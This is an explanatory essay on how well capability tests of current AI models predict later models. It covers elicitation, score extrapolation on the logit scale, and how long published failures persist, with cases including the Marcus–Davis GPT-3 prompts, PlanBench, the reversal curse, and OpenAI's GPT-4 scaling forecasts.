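# Whether tests of current AI models predict the abilities of later ones

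## What a test of one model can say about the next

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do or what its developer allows. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, government institutes run them to look for dangerous abilities, and academics run them to compare different companies' models. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. This ability lets them answer questions, write code or operate other software.

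A test result describes one model on one date. But companies planning next year's safeguards and legislators drafting rules that take effect in two years need to know about models that nobody has built yet. Tests of current models are much of the evidence they have. The quality of that evidence depends on the kind of result and on what they want to predict.

### How an evaluation works

Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester gives each task to the model through a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools during the test. The model writes an answer or carries out a series of actions, the scoring rule marks the outcome right or wrong, and the score is the share of tasks solved. The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets, how much computation it may use on each, and whether it may run code, and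 these decisions can change the score a great deal.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: writing prompts that break a task into steps, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such techniques helped as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. It also suggests that a well-elicited model may be a cheap preview of later ones.

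*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, describes how two researchers, Glazunov and Brand, raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. A percentage score can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or below, so anyone who saw only the first result would have thought the model nearly incapable of those tasks. The paper says there will always be some further way to improve the result, and it leaves open how much effort is enough.

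### Level, rate and arrival

Testers who have results for this year's frontier models, the most capable ones at that date, may want to predict the level next year's models will reach on a task that present models can already do in part. They may also want to predict the rate at which models will improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models from many benchmarks on one scale, estimates that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Both kinds of forecast extend a quantity that somebody has already measured.

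Predicting when models will gain an ability that none has yet is a different problem, because there are no scores to extrapolate from. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add size, data and computation, but that a single ability can improve abruptly. The paper compares this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.

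*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same distinction between overall error, which one can extrapolate from smaller models, and the particular skills a larger model will acquire. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge and disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. One of its examples is again addition, where accuracy on large numbers rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. That gain came from a better way of prompting, so some of the recorded surprises probably reflect changes in how abilities were elicited.

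### Scores near zero

Some of the abruptness also arises because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. As an ability improves steadily, its score therefore tends to trace an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the top. The usual model is the logistic curve, which becomes a straight line if one replaces the score p with its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

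If a hypothetical ability gains 4 logits a year, its score rises from 1% (−4.60 logits) to 2% (−3.89 logits) in 0.18 years, or about two months. It then takes a little under a year to gain the remaining 3.89 logits and reach 50% (0 logits). A straight line through the same two scores rises one percentage point every two months, so it takes more than eight years to reach 50%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than eight, but the straight-line forecast would look reasonable until the middle of the first year.

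The GPT-3 addition results look less abrupt on this scale. The rise in accuracy from 8% to 80% is 3.8 logits over nearly four doublings of model size, or about one logit per doubling.

Early scores are still hard to use. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, scores of 1% and 2% mean one solved task and two. If luck raised the second result from two tasks to three, the estimated rate would rise from 4 logits a year to more than 6. The forecaster also has to assume that the rate will stay the same. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a different curve to the recent record and finds a levelling-off "highly plausible", though it acknowledges judging the fit on the same data that produced it.

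Benchmark scores do not distinguish between models when they are all near the bottom or all near the top. Scores bunched near the top, known as saturation, are common. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The paper tries to estimate models' ability on harder tasks from how they solve tasks they all get right. A language model compares two models' written solutions, and the researchers convert these judgements into an ability estimate, using older models of known ability as reference points. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using saturated scores alone. But with reference models from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, even though it compared those models' own solutions.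 Developers had trained these models to work through a problem at length before answering.

When a model fails all 50 tasks of a benchmark, there are no correct solutions to compare. The textbook error bar for a proportion is a multiple of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, even though 50 failures don't prove that the model could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) identifies this as one of several ways in which the standard formula misleads on small benchmarks. A better approach is to find the highest true success rate that would still produce 50 straight failures one time in twenty, by solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials in which no patient has had a side effect, gives the general solution, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error and n is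 the number of patients or, here, tasks. For 50 tasks it comes to 5.8%. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends, puts the upper limit at about 7% because it divides the 5% risk between both ends of the interval.

If the ability grows at 4 logits a year, a score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with very different success rates for later models.

| True success rate | Chance of solving 0 of 50 | Time until the rate is 50% |
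|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5% | 8 months |
| 2% | 36% | 12 months |
| 1% | 61% | 14 months |
| 0.1% | 95% | 21 months |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 28 months |
| 0% | 100% | never |

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and similarly difficult. Real benchmarks contain clusters of related tasks, so 50 tasks of five kinds provide less evidence than 50 independent tasks would, and the limit on the true rate is even looser.

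### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

If a model solves a task, the ability exists under the conditions of the test, and later models will normally have it too. A success can overstate the model's ability in two ways, though it still shows something about what is possible. First, the answers may have been in the training data. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, reports that GPT-4's accuracy on a set of physics questions fell from 65% on public questions to 26% on freshly generated ones. Second, the test may be easier than real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent whose code ran correctly but needed a good deal of human repair before anyone could use it in a real project.

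A failure is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. The tester may have elicited the ability badly, the model may be too small or have had too little training, or something in its design may prevent it from succeeding. Only a design obstacle gives a strong reason to expect the failure to last, but an outside observer can't tell these causes apart. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper, discusses the trouble language models had counting the letters in "strawberry". The software splits the word into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model receives it, so the model has no direct access to the letters. The paper compares this to a limit of perception and warns against inferring much about the model's reasoning from the failure.

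*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its unsolved problems how to tell whether a model fails because it lacks an ability or because nobody prompted it correctly. It also raises the question of how to prove that a model lacks an ability without trying every possible input.

A model's success on a task can be stronger evidence about a later model than its failure. Suppose today's model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and a later model solves 85, including all of the original 40. For a task picked at random, the odds that the later model fails it are 15 to 85. If we know that today's model failed the task, the odds rise to 15 to 45, because the later model fails 15 of those 60 tasks and solves the other 45. That is about 1.9 times the original odds, but the later model is still three times as likely to solve the task as to fail it. If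 today's model solved the task, the odds that the later model fails it drop to zero.

A failure is therefore weaker evidence the more models improve between the two tests. If the later model solved only 45 tasks, five of them new, the same failure would multiply the odds that the later model also fails by nine, to 55 to 5. Failures are good evidence about the next small update but poor evidence about a model several generations later.

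The persistence rate is the share of failures found in one model that a later model still shows. In the first version of the example it is 15 out of 60, or 25%, and in the second it is 55 out of 60, or 92%. A forecaster cannot compute the rate before the later model exists, and has to estimate it from earlier pairs of models. The rate also averages over failures with different causes, so it may not be accurate for any one cause. Failures of elicitation can disappear without a new model, while failures of design should persist until someone changes the design.

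A measured persistence rate can be too low for two reasons. First, researchers publish the failures that surprise them, and developers who read about these failures may train against those examples. Second, some failures are due to chance. A model with an even chance of solving each task will fail about half of them in a single run, then solve about half of those failures in a second run without having improved. To separate progress from luck, testers need to run both models repeatedly under the same harness.

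### Lasting limits or the date of the test

Fodor expects the important failures to last, arguing that language models pick up superficial regularities from enormous amounts of text without learning the structure of the problems, and that reasoning models rely on the same mechanisms. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers added irrelevant information to school arithmetic questions. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, lost 17 points.

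The opposing view is that a model's failure on a test mostly reflects when the test was run. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects cases in which forecasters underestimated progress. They predicted that scores on MMLU, a broad examination of school and professional knowledge, would rise from 44% to 57.1%, but the actual figure was 67.5%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024.

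Each side can cite some of the other's evidence. A loss of 17 points shows that a failure persisted, but it is also much smaller than a loss of 65, although the two figures come from different models and the larger one is a worst case. Fodor distrusts the jump on FrontierMath because OpenAI, whose model achieved it, had helped to fund the benchmark and held at least some of the solutions. Fodor does not deny that scores rise, but claims that they rise without a matching gain in general ability, and a higher score on the same questions cannot refute that. A low persistence rate would count against the claim only if the later model also solved fresh versions of the tasks, which nobody could have used to train it.

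## Failures that later models overcame, and failures that lasted

Fodor's argument and the opposing one lead to different predictions about whether a published failure will persist several models later. A few critics described failures precisely enough for others to rerun the tests and check these predictions.

### The Marcus and Davis prompts

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a set of short prompts that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 completed badly. Given a prompt in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 put the total at five. It also completed a prompt about someone who grew up in Hamburg by saying that the person spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that learning from text alone had failed despite every advantage, and that it was time to invest in other approaches.

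GPT-3 came out a few months later. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, an early retest, reports that GPT-3 handled Marcus's examples well. But the tester also changed the prompt, telling the model that it was talking to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers questions clearly and correctly, so some of the improvement may have come from the new prompt.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then wrote a new list of 157 tests for GPT-3, most of them pairs that ran the same prompt at two settings (Marcus and Davis, 2020, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*). OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance who had it, ran the tests. Marcus and Davis graded the answers themselves and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. In one failure, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice,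 drinks it and dies. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution is to saw the door in half. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a magazine article on the tests, Marcus and Davis argued that the model had a poor grasp of reality.

They also warned that their totals were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and had tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record of it.

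In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. By his own marking, it got between five and seven of the nine right, and four and a half of the six. He also tried a similar prompt alongside each one, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples to the training data. He attributed a few of the remaining failures to the prompts. For example, the model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus had counted as an error in GPT-2. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they speak fluent English. When he asked for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English.

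In response, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran nearly the whole list, 80 prompts, on the newer version in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed responses, which raised the success rate from 45% to 50%. They found the answers less bizarre and the errors subtler, but some answers had got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

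A five-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With 157 tests in one year and 80 in the other, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 18. The near-duplicates in the 2020 list make the true interval wider. The rerun is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3 had improved as much as Alexander's six prompts suggested, but it doesn't show that the improvement was slight.

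*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that the next model, GPT-4, answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly, again by the tester's own marking. The persistence rate on those prompts fell from between 23% and 37% in 2022, depending on how strictly the answers are marked, to zero in 2023. But with only 15 prompts, zero failures is compatible with a true persistence rate as high as 18%, by the method used earlier for a score of 0 out of 50.

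### How choosing failed prompts exaggerates progress

Davis and Marcus accused Alexander of "tipping the scales", because a retest of old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose two equally good models each pass 80 of 100 prompts, and chance alone decides which ones. The second model passes 16 of the 20 prompts that the first one failed, so a tester who reruns only those 20 sees the score jump from 0% to 80%. The second model would also fail 16 of the 80 prompts that the first one passed, but the tester never runs them.

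The newer GPT-3's result on Alexander's six prompts may have been a fluke, as Marcus suggested in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. If the model had an even chance on each prompt, which is roughly its success rate on the full list, it would get four or more of the six right about a third of the time. Luck doesn't explain GPT-4's result, however. A model with an even chance on each prompt would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts, and even one with an 80% chance on each would do so less than 4% of the time.

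The calculation assumes that the two models fail independently. But similar models tend to fail the same prompts, so choosing prompts that the earlier model failed makes the later model look worse than it is. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains this with test sets that people build by talking to a model until it makes a mistake. That model scores zero on the set by construction, and a similar model will also score badly, however able it is. Marcus and Davis's list had some of this bias because AI Dungeon had already failed every prompt on it.

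Developers may also train on published failures. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets that at first got rambling, inconsistent answers and later got the same sensible answer every time. This could reflect a correction by hand, but it could also reflect a general change in the model, since Davis and Marcus found that the 2022 version varied much less from one run to the next.

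Marcus made the same point about his own examples, noting that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training data. In the comments on the GPT-4 retest, one reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained on the prompts. Another replied that the posts available online contained GPT-3's bad answers, so just training on them might not help a model much. A third had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is too few to settle the question, which would require running a large set of new prompts on both models.

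Marcus's main reply was that fixing examples leaves the general weakness in place. He and Davis had sorted their prompts into kinds of reasoning, such as physical, biological and social, and he said that no model had solved any of these kinds. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. Alexander's prediction that particular failures would go away can be true of the same model as Marcus's prediction that new ones of the same kind would be easy to find.

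Marcus's prediction is harder to check, because anyone who keeps looking will find a failure in almost any model. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, published further failures and described them as "somewhat cherry-picked". These examples show that failures still existed, but not how common they were. A commenter on the GPT-4 retest suggested a better approach: if some class of problems stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which successive models do badly.

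### A bet on image composition

*My Bet* was mainly about images. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, often drew everything in a prompt but combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought that following such prompts required an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be as hard as building general AI.

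Alexander and an opponent bet $100 on five image prompts, including one with a fox and one with a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. The best image model of June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, at least one attempt was correct in every detail. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history of the scores.

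| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Judges disagreed about which scenes counted. In September 2022 Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, crediting Imagen with three scenes. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his staff to evaluate the images. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The robot drawn as a farmer didn't look like a farmer, and its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. In late 2024 he credited Imagen 3 with three scenes, while a reader credited it with four in *Checking in on Scott's composition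 image bet with Imagen 3*. The final judge was the writer Gwern, whom both parties had named in the original terms. He accepted all five scenes.

Forecasters were right that image models would improve, but they expected it too soon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) drew 85 forecasters, whose combined estimate was a 90% chance of a win that year. The win came about a year and a half later than that.

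The terms were also generous in allowing ten attempts per scene, since a model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success. Alexander later agreed that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which seemed to get some scenes right by coincidence. GPT-4o drew all five correctly on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than the terms required.

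In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered composition. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also cited weak results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. But GPT-4o did succeed on a prompt that was not part of the bet, correctly drawing a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Marcus called the model markedly better than DALL-E 2.

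Training on the bet's prompts is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same model handled some new combinations and failed on longer or stranger ones. Alexander found this too when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball and a newspaper, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the model to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind, though he said he couldn't prove it. Marcus expects such counterexamples to still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

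### Old failures in new papers

Researchers can also keep citing a failure after later models have overcome it. One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who added misleading sentences to the passages of a reading test and found that strong systems did much worse. The best system in that study scored 39 on the harder version of the altered test. XLNet-Base, a 2019 model, scored 69. Papers published after that still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

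Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The analyses typically came almost three years after the model's release. On one set of commonsense questions, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa got 96% right. Anyone who reviewed the literature at the time would have compared the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones.

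Bowman recommends that anyone who reports a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a model like it. The rule doesn't apply to successes, because developers deliberately reproduce those from one generation to the next and have no reason to reproduce failures. Successes don't always carry over, though. Developers aim for better averages, so individual answers can get worse, as happened with the frogs, and on a few tasks larger models do worse overall, a pattern called inverse scaling.

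Some critics make a stronger claim, that a limitation follows from how language models work and will therefore outlast any particular model. Bowman discusses an influential argument by Bender and Koller that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and things outside language, and Bowman accepts the argument under that definition. But the argument has no implications for how well a model can do tasks that take place entirely in text. A program could translate perfectly and still lack meaning in this sense. A later model can count against a claim about design only if the claim includes a more specific prediction.

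### Planning under disguise

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) tests one such claim, that language models retrieve plans resembling ones they have read rather than working plans out. Most of its problems come from Blocksworld, where the model must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because the logic is identical, but a model that relies on familiar wording should do much worse on the disguised one.

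In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best standard language model solved about 63% of ordinary planning problems, but no standard model solved even 5% of the disguised versions. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

The jump shows that the near-total failure wasn't a fixed property of language models. The gap between 97.8% and 52.8% shows that wording still mattered a lot, so the proposed mechanism was also partly right about o1-preview. The model's score fell to about 24% on ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also recognised only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible, and often produced a plan for the others.

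Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested again whether language models can plan in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, using harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the score of every language model they tested, but by less than in earlier studies. Language models still have this weakness in a milder form, but the conclusion that they cannot plan no longer holds.

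It is debatable whether reasoning models count as the same kind of system as earlier language models. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argues that they do because they are language models with a lot of additional reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outcomes. Someone who predicted only that more text and larger models would not be enough could reply that developers did have to add something. But the broader forecast, that planning would need a different kind of machine, fails.

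### Composing steps, and recalling facts in reverse

Long multiplication shows a similar limit in a simpler setting. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and did far worse on longer ones. They argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen in training instead of learning the general procedure. They also argued that small errors at each step compound, so long calculations almost always fail.

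A much smaller transformer later learned to multiply multi-digit numbers. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on multiplication with every intermediate step written out, then gradually removed the steps. The final model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps down. Since the same type of network can do the task, GPT-4's failure came largely from how it had learned multiplication. But the small model was trained only for this task, so the result doesn't refute the wider claim about combining steps in unfamiliar problems.

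Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer required to answer immediately can solve only a restricted class of problems, and that this class grows when the model can write more intermediate steps. The limit is on how much computation fits into a single pass through the network. Reasoning models get around it by making many passes, which helps explain why many failures of older models on multi-step problems disappeared when reasoning models arrived.

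The proposed mechanism for the reversal curse has held up better. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a composer's name followed by the title of a work. The models answered well when asked in the same direction, but when asked in reverse they did no better than if they had never seen the fact, and larger models were no better than small ones. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

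The explanation is that these models learn by predicting the next word, so training on "A is B" teaches them to produce B after A but not A after B. If this is right, changing the order of the training text should help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the problem by training models on both ordinary text and the same text with the word order reversed.

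The limitation is also narrower than its name suggests, because a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, as Berglund and colleagues noted. It fails when it must recall the fact from training, so a model that can search for the answer may never show the problem. The original celebrity questions have become poor tests, because discussion of the paper put many of the reversed facts online. A later model that names Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have been trained on text that states the fact in that order. Tests with invented facts avoid this problem, and they still showed the effect in 2025. Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, found that models handled reversals much better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had learned them through additional training.

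### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a claim of this kind about reasoning models themselves in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

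Reasoning models did no better than standard ones on easy puzzles. They did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models had reached a basic limit on reasoning and did not follow explicit procedures reliably.

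The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came out within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus and later said it was a joke that had got out of hand and contained errors. Two of its objections still deserve an answer. The first is that long solutions did not fit within the models' output limit. The second is that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so the models scored zero for not solving them.

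The objection about output length applies only to the hardest cases. If each move takes about ten tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, and a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which does not. Accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the list of moves would take roughly 10,000 tokens. A model might still stop early because of the list's length, and the reply quoted model outputs that gave this reason. The reply also reported that several models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which shows that they could produce the procedure but not that they could carry it out move by move.

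The objection about River Crossing was correct, because the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable versions, and the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers let models give the solution in shorter stages, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks, which showed a real weakness.

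A model's score can collapse suddenly on larger puzzles even if the model is still reasoning and is as reliable on each move as before. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time completes the 127 moves for seven disks 88% of the time, the 1,023 moves for ten disks 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks practically never. At 99% per move, its success rate drops from 28% at seven disks to almost nothing at ten. Compounding errors don't explain Apple's more interesting finding, that the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

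If errors on single moves are the problem, catching them should solve it. Meyerson and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) divided the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, gave each move to separate copies of a small language model and let the copies vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. People had designed the division and supplied the strategy, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model could have found the solution unaided. But anyone who had predicted from the Apple result that systems built from language models could not carry out long procedures would have been wrong within six months.

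### Reading clocks

In 2026, language models that accept images were still bad at reading analogue clocks, a task most adults find easy. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* tests whether a model can tell if a clock shows a valid time and, if it does, read that time, including the seconds and the date where shown. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported the first results in 2025. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, against 89.1% for people. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL leads a later version of the leaderboard with 39.4%. By April 2026, the top score was 50.1%, against 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

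The persistence rate between the best model of 2025 and the best model of 2026 was about 58%, assuming the later model could read every clock the earlier one could. The comparison is rough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro itself scores 18.9% on the later leaderboard, so the test or the scoring must have changed. Even so, the failure has lasted through several generations of models, though it has become less common.

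The benchmark's creators suggest that the task may require reasoning about the image itself, which is difficult for models that reason in text. Their leaderboard offers some support for this. The version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length scored 14.4%, while the version that answers directly scored 39.4%. GPT-5 scored 11.1% with its reasoning set to high and 32.8% in its chat version. More written reasoning, which greatly improved planning, does not seem to help here and may even hurt. But the versions also differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated the cause.

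Scores also depend on the type of clock. GPT-4o scored 54.8% in a Chinese study of dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges, and 5% on ClockBench. Conde, a researcher who had tested models on synthetic clock images, argued in IEEE Spectrum (2025) that models need extensive training and testing on varied inputs. A developer could probably raise the score by adding more clocks to the training data, so a fair retest would need unfamiliar clock faces.

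## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones: the case of GPT-4

While training GPT-4, OpenAI forecast some of the model's results, which is harder than comparing two existing models by retesting old failures. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, both close to the actual results. One was of the model's error in predicting text, and the other was of its success at writing short programs.

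OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models because a training run that large costs too much to repeat. Engineers normally improve a training method by trying many versions of it. OpenAI instead needed methods that behaved the same way at every size, so that it could make its choices on small models and rely on them for the large one.

### The forecast of loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. The model's loss on a text is the average over all the tokens.

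A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training computation. OpenAI used

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the final loss, C is the training computation, and a, b and c are constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because no model can predict text perfectly.

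OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most about a ten-thousandth of its computation. It measured their loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a, b and c to the results. It then put GPT-4's planned computation into the formula to predict the model's final loss. It made this prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of the run's early results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve. OpenAI shows the match in a graph but gives neither the size of the error nor the fitted constants.

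The constant c affects the prediction a good deal over such a large extrapolation. Suppose c is 1.2, and the rest of the loss is 1.0 at a ten-thousandth of the final computation and falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computation. The formula then predicts a final loss of 1.2 + 0.8^4, or 1.61. A forecaster who left out c would see the total loss fall by about 10% between the last two small models, assume it would keep falling at that rate, and predict 1.43.

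### The forecast of coding success

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. The model writes a function in the Python language, and the scoring software runs the function on test cases. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. OpenAI found that, for a suitable set of problems, the average of the logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

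Here E is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. If the left side is 4.6 for a small model, its typical pass rate is 1%. If each tenfold increase in computation then halves the left side, the typical pass rate rises to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. The formula can predict this growth from the small model onward because the logarithm changes steadily from the start.

The method fails when a pass rate is zero, since zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. A model with a true pass rate of 1% needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a model with a rate of 0.01% needs almost 30,000.

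OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded a prediction for each group, based on models trained with at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

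This is good evidence that a developer can forecast some abilities across a thousandfold increase in computation. But the evidence comes entirely from OpenAI, which recorded the predictions internally, chose which group to plot, and withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method. Outsiders can't train a matching series of small models, so they have to work from the published scores of many companies' models. The forecast also covered only problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally, so it doesn't show whether a developer can predict when a new ability will appear.

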